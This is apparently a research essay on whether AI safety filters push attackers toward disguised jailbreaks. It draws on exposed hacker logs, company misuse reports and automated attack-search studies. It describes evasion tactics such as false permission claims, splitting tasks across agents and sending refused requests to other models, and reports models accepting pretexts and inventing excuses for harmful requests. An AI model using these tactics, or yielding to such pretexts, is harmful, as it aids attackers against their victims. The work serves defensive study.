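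But votes are a rough measure of success. The site listed the most popular jailbreaks first, so they could collect more votes because more people saw them. Votes also measure what visitors liked rather than what people sent to chatbots. The rise in the miss rate is good evidence that detectors need updating, but it provides only weak evidence about what caused the rise.

The detector was easy to update because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to recognise most of the new ones and learn from them. Each week it labelled the new requests itself and then trained on those labels. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as having people label every earlier request.

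The same method could make a detector worse at spotting mimicry. If the detector misclassifies a new kind of disguised request as harmless, the method adds that request to the training data as a harmless example. The next version may then be even more likely to miss such requests. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails against completely new attacks.

They therefore built a second detector that tests what a suspected jailbreak does. It separates the jailbreak from its payload, combines the jailbreak with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed. It is less suited to detecting neutral rewording, because a reworded request has no separate jailbreak to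 remove and test.

### Counting attacks by their tone

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against an arms race. It draws on 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including general chatbot use and red-teaming events at a hacking conference. In a sample of about 104,000, it compares jailbreak attempts with normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed a negligible difference and three a small one.

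Only one collection, WildChat, covered a long enough period to show a trend. The complexity and toxicity of its users' messages stayed about the same, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic. Most of this drop came at once, in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to OpenAI's models. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while safeguards improve.

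Attackers didn't respond to the June update with more complicated requests, although one might expect them to if filters select for disguise. But the study would miss well-disguised requests because it relied on software that scored each side of a conversation for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both sides scored above a threshold, and as a failed one if only the user's side did. The rest, about 95% of conversations, counted as normal.

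A politely worded request for dangerous instructions would therefore count as normal even if the chatbot answered it in full. The answer might not register as toxic either, because toxicity scores mainly respond to offensive language, which dangerous instructions need not contain. Someone who swears at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet, however, could count as having attempted a jailbreak.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for harmful instructions in toxic language, and a chatbot gives 300 of them a toxic answer. After an update, it refuses all 1,000. Then 400 of them ask politely in a new conversation and get the instructions. By this method, successful jailbreaks would fall from 300 to zero, even though harmful answers rose to 400.

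Complexity is also the wrong measure if attackers use mimicry, since a request that imitates an ordinary one should be about as complex. The study does count against the idea that filters drive typical users to write ever more elaborate jailbreaks. It is also weak evidence against a mass switch from toxic to polite requests, which would have lowered the average toxicity of users' messages. But if only a few hundred attackers among a million conversations made that switch, the average would hardly change.

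### Prompt logs that hackers left exposed

Programming assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep logs on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, described logs from hackers who had used such tools. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

A complete log records what someone asked, how the model responded and what the person tried next, whether or not a filter flagged anything. Such logs are therefore much better evidence of adaptation than jailbreaks collected from websites.

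Talos found that many hackers claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. Others described their work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses in its systems. The models generally accepted these claims without proof. Some hackers split a task across several sessions and files, but Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

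In one case, an operator wanted to send what looked like account notices to huge lists of email addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the people on the lists had never signed up and that the plan was close to phishing. After arguing about the law, the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own website, and the model withdrew its objection. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies, much as the models tested by Yong and Bach invented excuses for harmful requests.

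This is fairly clear evidence of adaptation. The operator made a false claim after the model objected, and it worked. But the operator might have told the same story to a human colleague who objected, so we can't be certain that they learned anything from the filter.

Another hacker lied from the start, claiming to be testing their home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic. The model built the basic tools before it began to resist, as evidence of a real attack network appeared, including nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Despite repeated refusals, the hacker kept making much the same claim, that the devices were harmless test machines, rather than writing a better disguise.

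Some disguises took more preparation. One fraudster saved a claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session. The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into networks automatically, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents and described the tasks in neutral terms. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

Talos believes that Hephaestus's operators chose the neutral wording to avoid refusals. It is harder to tell whether they divided the work among agents for the same reason, because programmers also divide honest projects among specialised agents, and a task that looks harmless because it is small may not be meant as a disguise.

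The models did refuse some requests firmly. In the logs of one Portuguese-speaking tester, a model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the same person got help with password attacks after a short claim of ownership. Models also asked some self-described bug hunters to prove they had permission, but sometimes continued when the users repeated the words "bug bounty".

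Honest security work can look the same. One person gave the model the permitted targets, forbidden methods and possible rewards from a real bug bounty, and Talos thinks this person was probably a legitimate researcher. In other cases, Talos could not tell whether someone had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

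The logs also come from people who made a mistake. Hackers who prepare careful disguises may also be more careful with their files, which could explain some of the crudeness that Talos found.

### Attacks that companies caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and it warns that they aren't typical of misuse.

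One case that suggests sorting involved an Iranian group building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small tasks. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two other units linked to Iran's security agencies, but helped with much of their surveillance software. This resembles the gap that Karne measured between blunt and indirect requests, but the size of the gap here is unknown because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split-up work.

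Several other cases show someone adapting after a refusal or objection:

- A Russian operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to help score radio station staff partly on their politics. When Claude objected to the political part, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept it.
- The builders of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording, while working towards the same capability.
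- A user linked to Chinese state security failed to get a report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

In each case the same person faced resistance, tried again and got much of what they wanted.

Attackers who tried again did not always get everything they wanted. The Russian operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a story based on anonymous sources. If the new story was less useful to the operator, the refusal prevented some harm even though the operator kept trying.

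In the report's clearest example of selection, an AI developer wanted Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic restricts, to help train its own model. The developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the developer then used the techniques that worked in a larger operation. Variation, unequal success and copying all happened within one organisation. The developer wasn't asking for instructions to cause physical harm, but someone who was could look for working techniques in the same way.

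Other operations needed little disguise because their requests were already ordinary. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people who chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of a normal role-play service, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio defrauded customers by telling them that these people were real, which no single conversation revealed.

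Influence operations also rely heavily on ordinary writing. OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. Requests for articles and comments would probably look much the same if chatbots had no filters. A harmless-looking request from a harmful operation therefore does not by itself show that anyone disguised it.

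### Refused requests that went elsewhere

The Talos logs include one clear case of displacement. A Spanish-speaking hacker was looking for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and the model resisted. The hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the hacker's AI agent copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

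In this case, switching seems to have taken little effort apart from the time spent arguing. The log shows the order of events, so the refusals very likely caused the switch. It can't show how many other people switched after being refused, or how many failed to find a model good enough for their purpose.

Anthropic found displacement on a larger scale in biology. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform's developers had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

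Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if any request Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. If such a system worked perfectly, Anthropic would see fewer dangerous requests even though the researchers were sending as many as before.

The research had possible medical uses, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. Displacement here means only that a blocked request went elsewhere, not that a weapons programme moved. The customers may not have known about the refusal, because the platform handled it for them.

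The conduct of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, provides evidence of motive. Zhipu wanted to train its own models on American models' answers to cybersecurity problems. It first tried Anthropic's Fable, but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its employees then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic reports that they chose these models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker.

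Displacement can still reduce harm if the replacement is less useful to the attacker. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design, though here the company is judging its own safeguards. Counting answers isn't enough to measure harm, because an answer from a weak model may help an attacker much less than one from a strong model.

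OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes the use of several models as increasingly common among the operations the company disrupts, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operations may use different models at different stages. But this doesn't show that refusals drove people to other models, since a person may use two tools simply because they do different jobs. One Russian operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for a separate video generator.

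Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or its counterpart Mythos. Fable was available for only part of the period, so misuse had less time to appear. The strong safeguards may also have deterred some attackers or sent them to weaker models, as they did with Zhipu. But some attackers may have used a disguise that Anthropic didn't detect. Each of these would leave the same gap in the company's records.

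### What each record can show

| Record | Sorting | Adaptation | Displacement | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared jailbreaks | No, because failed requests are missing | A hint, because new versions spread | No | No |
| Public conversations scored for toxicity | No, because polite attacks count as normal | Weak evidence against a mass change in tone | No | No |
| Hackers' exposed logs | A hint, because models refused some versions of a task and accepted others | Yes, in individual cases | Yes, in one clear case | No |
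| Companies' case reports | A hint, because openly malicious requests did worse | Yes, in individual cases | Yes, in several cases | No |

No source in the table measures how common an effect is. Talos doesn't count how many hackers used each disguise, and neither Talos nor Anthropic's case studies follow a known group of refused people to see what share reworded their requests, went elsewhere or stopped. Three cases of adaptation could turn up whether nearly everyone who was refused adapted or almost nobody did.

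A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the sample leaves out accounts whose disguises got past both.

None of these sources makes a proper before-and-after comparison either. Creo and colleagues saw a change in ChatGPT's answers in June 2023, but their method couldn't track politely worded attacks. Company case reports usually begin when an investigator notices something suspicious, which may be long after the user learned how to phrase a request.

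The companies already have much of the information needed to do better. For example, they could compare users a classifier refused by mistake with users who asked similar harmless questions and got an answer. The result might not apply to attackers, but it would show how often a refusal by itself makes honest users reword a request.

### Whether cheap pretexts fit the claim

The crude disguises in the Talos logs may seem to count against the claim that filters select for disguise. If filters favoured harmless-looking attacks, we might expect hackers to use a more convincing disguise than an unsupported claim of ownership.

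But attackers have no reason to disguise a request more than they need to get it past a filter. If a one-sentence claim is enough, an elaborate jailbreak wastes time, as it would for the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model. We would therefore expect attackers to use simple pretexts when those work.

These records count against the stronger claim that today's filters are producing increasingly sophisticated attackers. Talos saw simple methods in 2026, and Creo and colleagues saw no rise in complexity in their older data. Because the two sources are quite different and have different weaknesses, their agreement is some evidence against that claim. A few attackers may still be developing much better disguises, especially if they value the payload enough to keep trying.

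It is also unclear how many of the pretexts were responses to filters. Honest penetration testers often begin by explaining whose system they are testing, because this helps the model do the job. A hacker may copy that habit or describe a criminal project as a contest without ever having been refused. A claim that appears only after an objection, as in the bulk email case, is better evidence of a response to filters than one in the opening message.

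Some of the pretexts may also have been unnecessary. If a model would have helped with the plain request anyway, the filter did not select for the pretext. Researchers could test this by rerunning recorded requests in a secure setting, with and without the claim of permission. Far fewer refusals with the claim would show that it helps requests get past the filter.

Showing that attackers claim to have permission because of the filter requires a different comparison. Some people, like the Spanish-speaking hacker, use both a filtered model and an uncensored one. If they make the claim only to the filtered model, the filter is probably the reason. If they make it to both, it is more likely to be a habit.

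## Testing the claim with automated attack search

Researchers can rerun an automated attack with the filter switched off and everything else unchanged, which they can't do with a human hacker's work.

### How a search can isolate the filter's effect

Evolutionary search finds good solutions by trial and error. A program starts with a population of candidates, such as antenna designs. It varies them, scores each one, keeps the best and repeats the process with those. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good answer but can't work one out directly.

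In an automated attack search against a refusal filter, the candidates are wordings of a harmful request, and each wording's score depends on whether it gets a harmful answer. The search has variation, unequal success and copying by design, so what remains to be tested is what the filter selects for. Researchers could run the search once with the filter's output in the score and once without it. If both runs start with the same wordings and vary them in the same way, any extra disguise in the first run comes from the filter.

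The invented filter blocks 99% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones. If 10% of the starting wordings are disguised and the search keeps only those that get past the filter, 87% of the survivors are disguised after one round and more than 99% after two. If the score leaves out the filter's verdict, the share stays at 10%, or falls to about 5% after one round if disguise makes half of the answers useless.

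This comparison can mislead in two ways. A model with refusal training also acts as a filter, so a search that ignores the classifier's verdict may still favour disguise. Rewording can also make a request harmless. Someone has to check that each wording still asks for something harmful, because a good filter should let harmless requests through.

In 2023, researchers proposed filters that blocked unnatural-looking text, and others then published searches for attacks that read like ordinary writing.

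### Published attacks against six filters

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful requests. The results were run through six filters, most of which checked both the request and the answer. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

One of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged all 417 harmless requests on similar subjects, so its catches don't show that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But OpenAI's o3, used as a filter, usually let through fewer than 5% of attempts and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests.

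Xin and colleagues conclude that attacks written to read naturally last longer. Their example rewords the request and places it inside a scenario. The results for GPT-4 Turbo support this only in part:

| Kind of attack | Success with no filter | Average share that got past a filter |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt tuned to the model, which doesn't look harmless | 97% | 8% |
| Natural rewording inside a scenario | 90% | 24% |
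| A request hidden in computer code | 54% | 28% |

Natural rewording did get past filters more often than the tuned prompt, but so did hiding the request in code. One filter missed nearly all prompts of both kinds, which raises both averages.

These figures mostly measure how a filter sorts attacks that were already published. Most of the attacks' inventors had not designed them to beat a separate filter, so the figures indicate how a new filter would handle old attacks when first installed, but not what attackers would do next.

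The same data allow a rough test of selection. Two of the attacks are programs that keep rewriting a request until the model answers. They succeeded on 94% and 98% of requests with Mistral-7B, but on only 16% and 31% with Llama 3.1. Llama Guard, which neither program used in its search, flagged 87% of the requests that each program wrote for Mistral, but only 67% and 71% of those they wrote for Llama 3.1.

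So the same programs, starting with the same payloads, produced more harmless-looking requests when the target was harder to attack. Xin and colleagues also observe that successful attacks on the Llama models tend to be stealthier. This is what we would expect if refusals select for disguise. However, many of the requests written for Llama 3.1 failed, and some may have lost their payload during the rewriting, in which case Llama Guard was right to pass them.

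### What a refusal tells the attacker

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary refusals help programs that search for attacks, because each refusal shows which version failed. An appendix reports a test of one such program against a filter that checks requests. The filter blocked 88% of the first tries. By the second step 26% of the attacks had succeeded, by the third 36%, by the fourth 80% and by the fifth 100%.

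The table covers only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the final figure had to be 100% and doesn't show how often attacks succeed overall. The later tries were probably better than the earlier ones, since 10% of the attacks succeeded at the third step and 44% at the fourth. If each attack had the same chance on every try, new successes would tend to become less common at each step, because fewer attacks would remain.

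The appendix doesn't show that refusals caused the improvement, because it doesn't compare the program with one that received no information about which requests were refused. Such a program might also have improved by repeatedly reworking its requests.

OpenAI ran a comparison closer to this in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). One attacking model got the same number of tries whether it made them independently or saw the target's response to each try before making the next. It succeeded more often when it saw the responses, especially when it had many tries.

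This is good evidence that feedback helps, although the attacker had more of it than a chatbot user gets. It had access to scores from models that judged its attempts, and sometimes to the probabilities the target model assigned to its words. The task was also to make a model break its developer's instructions, which isn't the same as getting harmful information.

Explaining a refusal can also help an attacker. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that check each of an AI agent's actions before it happens, with an attacker who can read every rejection message. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guardrail gave no explanation, and 39.3% when it followed handwritten rules for explaining its decisions. An explanation helps an honest user correct a request, but it can reveal a condition that an attacker could pretend to meet.

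Man and colleagues then developed better rules by testing them repeatedly against an attacker that learned from the messages. With these rules, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time and agents completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks. Most of the harm from explaining refusals therefore seems avoidable, at least for this kind of agent. But an attacker can tell that an action has failed even when the guardrail is silent, so the 30.3% success rate in that case still reflects some feedback.

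### Replying with a false success

If attack programs rely on feedback, a defender could give them false feedback. Zhao and colleagues built a system called ProAct that does this. When a model refuses a request, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks like the forbidden answer. Another model checks whether the reply is convincing. The attack program then records a success and stops.

ProAct was tested against four attack programs, on six models and four collections of harmful requests. In the best case, the attack success rate fell from 94% to zero. The average fall ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, which was already hard to attack, to 61 for a small Qwen model. The strongest program, which spreads its attack over a whole conversation, still succeeded against that Qwen model on more than half of the requests in every collection.

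The result supports the idea that these programs depend on accurate feedback about which attempts worked. In an evolutionary search, false successes would distort the scores, so the program would keep wordings that had failed. But much of ProAct's benefit comes simply from making the program stop searching too early.

The replies that fooled GPT-5 might not fool a person. Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-5 a sample of the replies, and it rated them 4.5 out of 5 for how fully they complied with the harmful request. But some of these replies are meaningless text presented as encoded instructions, and someone who tried to use one would soon find that out. An attacker who knows about the defence also has a reason to keep trying after an apparent success.

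False replies could also mislead honest users. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of usefulness, but they measured this with ordinary instructions that a model has little reason to refuse. ProAct responds to every refusal on safety grounds, including mistaken ones, so a biologist whose question looked dangerous could receive a convincing but false answer. A similar objection led Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible.

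### Training attacker and defender together

When Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer and a filter respond to each other, their strategies cycled. Several teams have now trained an attacking model and a defending model together over many rounds. Their results show whether the attacks that still work become better disguised, rarer or both.

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied computer code. An attacker edits a program to hide a known kind of security weakness, and a reviewer tries to spot it. The attacker is rewarded only if the program still works and an automated test can exploit the weakness, so a disguise that removes the weakness gets no reward. There is no separate reward for stealth, but once the reviewer recognises some sign of tampering, edits with that sign get less reward, and training steers the attacker away from them.

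The attacks became better disguised, and their success rate against the original reviewer rose from 19% to 37%. But the reviewer was also learning, and the attacks' success rate against its current version averaged 14%, with no clear trend.

Pahwa and colleagues also applied the method to jailbreaks, with an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a filter that tries to block them. The fully trained attacker had very different success rates against different filters:

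| Filter | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The co-trained filter, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| The co-trained filter, halfway through training | 31.5% |
| WildGuard, an outside filter | 27.8% |
| A filter trained against an attacker that did not learn | 18.6% |
| The co-trained filter at the end of training | 9.3% |

WildGuard was not used in training, yet the attacker's success rate against it rose from 12.4%. Disguises learned against one filter therefore seem to work on others, so one company's filter could make attacks harder for another company to catch. But an attack counted as successful only if it passed the filter and also got a harmful answer, so some of the increase may come from requests that were better at getting the model behind the filter to comply.

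*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison with and without a verdict. It describes an evolutionary search that keeps a growing collection of disguises and learns which to use. With up to 60 tries per request, the search got harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 78.2% of the requests in one test set. Without the step that examines why an attempt failed, it got them for 59.0%. A program that picked at random from an equally large fixed collection got them for 25.2%, so the number of disguises mattered less than how the search found and chose them.

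Qi and colleagues also trained filters on DARWIN's attacks. In one version, the attacker learned from the verdicts of the filter being trained. In another, they removed those verdicts from the steps that update the collection and choose between disguises. The first version's filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful requests across nine test sets, and the second's caught 91.7%.

The verdicts therefore changed the attacks in ways that made them better training material. This doesn't show that the attacks looked more harmless, because the researchers compared the filters, not the wording of the attacks. Even in the second version, the search only added disguises that had worked on another safety-trained model, so refusals still influenced which ones it added.

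OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest of these projects. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same training stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They trained it mostly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent obeys them instead of its user. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim.

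GPT-Red's early attacks were blunt commands, while some later ones imitated the target model's reasoning. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a method and recovered when the attacker found a new one. This looks like the arms race that Creo and colleagues did not find among ordinary chatbot users.

GPT-Red provides much less evidence about whether filters select for disguised jailbreaks. It had less training on them, and OpenAI rejected any attempt that did not resemble a plausible conversation with a user. The attacker would therefore have had to make its requests look ordinary even if the defender had not penalised odd-looking ones.

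Screens for training data could face similar pressure, since a model with enough attempts might learn to write harmful data that passes them.

### Whether the defender's gains carry over

A defender could do well in this kind of training by memorising its opponent's attacks, so the important test is how well it handles attacks from other sources. On 320 requests kept out of training, the jailbreak filter that Pahwa and colleagues trained cut attack success from 41.5% to 7.2%. It also raised the system's refusal rate on a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 2.1% to 3.8%.

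Their code reviewer's gains carried over less well. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 87% on the application it had trained on, where guessing would score 50%. On four unfamiliar applications, its accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, a gain about a third as large.

Qi and colleagues tested their filter on whole families of attacks that they had excluded from training. These attacks got past an early version 54% of the time and the final version 26% of the time. When the attacker used in training did not learn from the filter's verdicts, the attacks got past the final version 38% of the time. Training against an attacker that responds to the filter therefore helped the filter block unfamiliar attacks too.

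OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back several datasets and all material on coding agents for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red devised new attacks in the setting of a public competition, fewer than 4% worked, and none of the competition's human-written attacks did.

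OpenAI notes that the exercise leaves out other safeguards in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often. But all these figures are for prompt injection, where a model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page because they don't come from the user. A jailbreak does come from the user, so the model has to judge what the user is asking for.

A filter could also seem to resist new attacks because it had learned to block anything in an unusual style. Karne's retrained classifier did this when indirect wording appeared only in its harmful examples. To avoid this, Qi and colleagues also trained their filter on disguised versions of harmless requests. The final filter passed 80% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A version trained without the disguised harmless examples passed only 59%, and its pass rate on everyday practical questions was 82% instead of 99%. That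 version also caught more harmful requests, but perhaps only because it blocked more of everything.

### Why a tireless search overstates what people do

DARWIN made an average of 28 tries per request against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 against GPT-5.5. Someone who needed 28 tries would use about 14 accounts on a service that closed an account after two refusals. A program in an experiment doesn't risk being banned or reported, and its failed tries use only computing time. A person has to think of each new wording and may give up after two or three. Hours of human red teaming measure that effort more directly than a count of automated tries.

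These programs may also get credit for answers that a real attacker couldn't use, because most of the jailbreak experiments relied on another model to decide whether an answer was harmful. The code experiment was stricter, because the weakness had to work, but most dangerous instructions can't be tested safely in the same way.

DARWIN's 78.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would get past the same model. It isn't an upper limit either, because people may find kinds of attack that an automated search misses, as Wallace and colleagues caution about GPT-Red. An expert may also need only one missing detail and be able to ask for it in an ordinary question that no search would count as an attack.

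AI agents could narrow the gap between people and search programs, because an agent can keep rewording a request unattended. Even without GPT-Red's special training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red teamers at prompt injection with one attempt per task, and did considerably better when it could test its attempts on the target. The AI developer that tried thousands of techniques on Claude was already doing something similar outside the laboratory.

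An attacker would still need an agent to help, and a model with refusal training might decline. An uncensored model would be less likely to decline, even if it lacked the knowledge to produce the harmful instructions itself. The attacker could then use the uncensored model to write disguised requests and a stronger, filtered model to answer them. The number of attempts would depend less on the attacker's patience and more on how many the filtered service allowed. Refused attempts would also leave a record, and the company running the service could notice hundreds of rewordings of one request more easily than two or three.

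## Measuring what a disguise costs the attacker

An attacker who gets past a filter may still get a poor answer, and may have spent hours or days finding a disguise that works. If a filter neither worsens the answers nor adds to the work, it only changes how attacks look. Testers can measure both effects by comparing the answers to disguised requests with the answers the same model gives without safeguards, and by recording how much work each successful disguise took.

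### How much of the answer survives

Early papers on jailbreaks often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one reported success rate of 43%, for a disguise that only translated requests into a little-used language. The answers turned out to be mostly vague or incoherent. They therefore proposed a score that also measures usefulness:

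score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers on the same scale, counting non-refusals overstated the jailbreaks' success by 0.48 on average, while the new score overstated it by 0.01.

A low score could mean that the model withheld information or that the disguise made it less able to answer. To separate these explanations, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 forbidden questions and gave them to Dolphin, an uncensored model that would have answered without a jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to produce worse answers.

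But someone who tried every jailbreak on each question and kept the best answer would nearly always have got a perfect score, so the disguise would have added effort but hardly lowered the quality of the answers.

Grading harmful answers takes expertise, and even experts may not know what the model could have written unguarded. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. They define the loss, or "jailbreak tax", as:

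jailbreak tax = (unguarded accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / unguarded accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. If a model's accuracy is 80% without guardrails and 60% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because accuracy fell by a quarter.

Nikolić and colleagues found that some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while a program that kept rewriting the request cut accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%. Unlike Souly and colleagues, they found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

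The two papers' results also differ on rewriting programs, which Souly and colleagues rated among the most effective jailbreaks. The difference may come from the kinds of questions used. A mathematical answer is wrong if the rewriting changes one number or condition, but a grader may give high marks to a detailed answer to a slightly different question. If so, rewriting reduces an answer's usefulness most when the attacker needs something exact.

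Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two disguises that scattered the request and obfuscated the answer. Without a disguise, the model got 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions right. It got 32.3% right under one disguise and 49% under the other. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the more damaging disguise and about 49% under the other.

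Both disguises belong to families that got past Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. Attackers who used either one got much worse answers, so those classifiers did more than change how attacks looked. But one disguise worsened the answers less than the other, which suggests that an attacker could search for one that worsens them even less.

### Stronger models lose less to most disguises

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Under these jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

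Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and much of the difference came from how well the models could decode them. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Disguises without a cipher, such as role-play, mostly caused losses of less than 10% in every model from Claude Sonnet 4 upwards. Losses also tended to rise with the amount of text the jailbreak added. The one-sentence claims of permission in the hackers' logs would therefore probably cause almost no loss, although Zhu and colleagues did not test them.

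Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models lost no less than smaller ones. Both results could be right, because a stronger model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but it can't recover a detail that a rewriting program has removed from the question. The newer study's jailbreaks followed fixed templates and left the question intact.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on the type of task. Across all the Claude models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

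Attackers may also be able to avoid that loss. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, describes universal jailbreaks that supported long hacking tasks and appeared to preserve the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill.

An average over many jailbreaks can also mislead, because an attacker will choose one that gets past the filter and barely lowers the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured both properties, using 25 harmful biology requests and three Claude models guarded by classifiers. Most jailbreaks hardly ever got past the classifiers. Some complex ciphers got past between 52% and 92% of the time, but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated attack that searched for weaknesses in the classifier got past at least 92% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

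This classifier stopped most of the disguises. Several that got through lost a lot of accuracy, but not all of them did. In the automated attack, the versions that fooled the classifier best lost no more accuracy than the others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that companies should not count on a loss of quality when they argue that a model is safe to release. The filter's remaining protection is the skill and resources needed to run such an attack.

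### One defence through two generations

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the effort spent attacking its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The first version used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. About 183 red teamers attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, with prizes of up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even at half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*.

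The most successful reports mainly reworded harmful questions as innocent ones or drew out very long answers, which earned marks by including more information. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful intent obvious, though these work on models without classifiers. As sorting predicts, the filter stopped the openly harmful attacks and let some harmless-looking ones through.

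Those disguises probably did make the answers worse. The Anthropic team believes that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's, and that the red teamers had exploited the marking scheme more than they had exploited the classifiers. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best red teamer got answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports.

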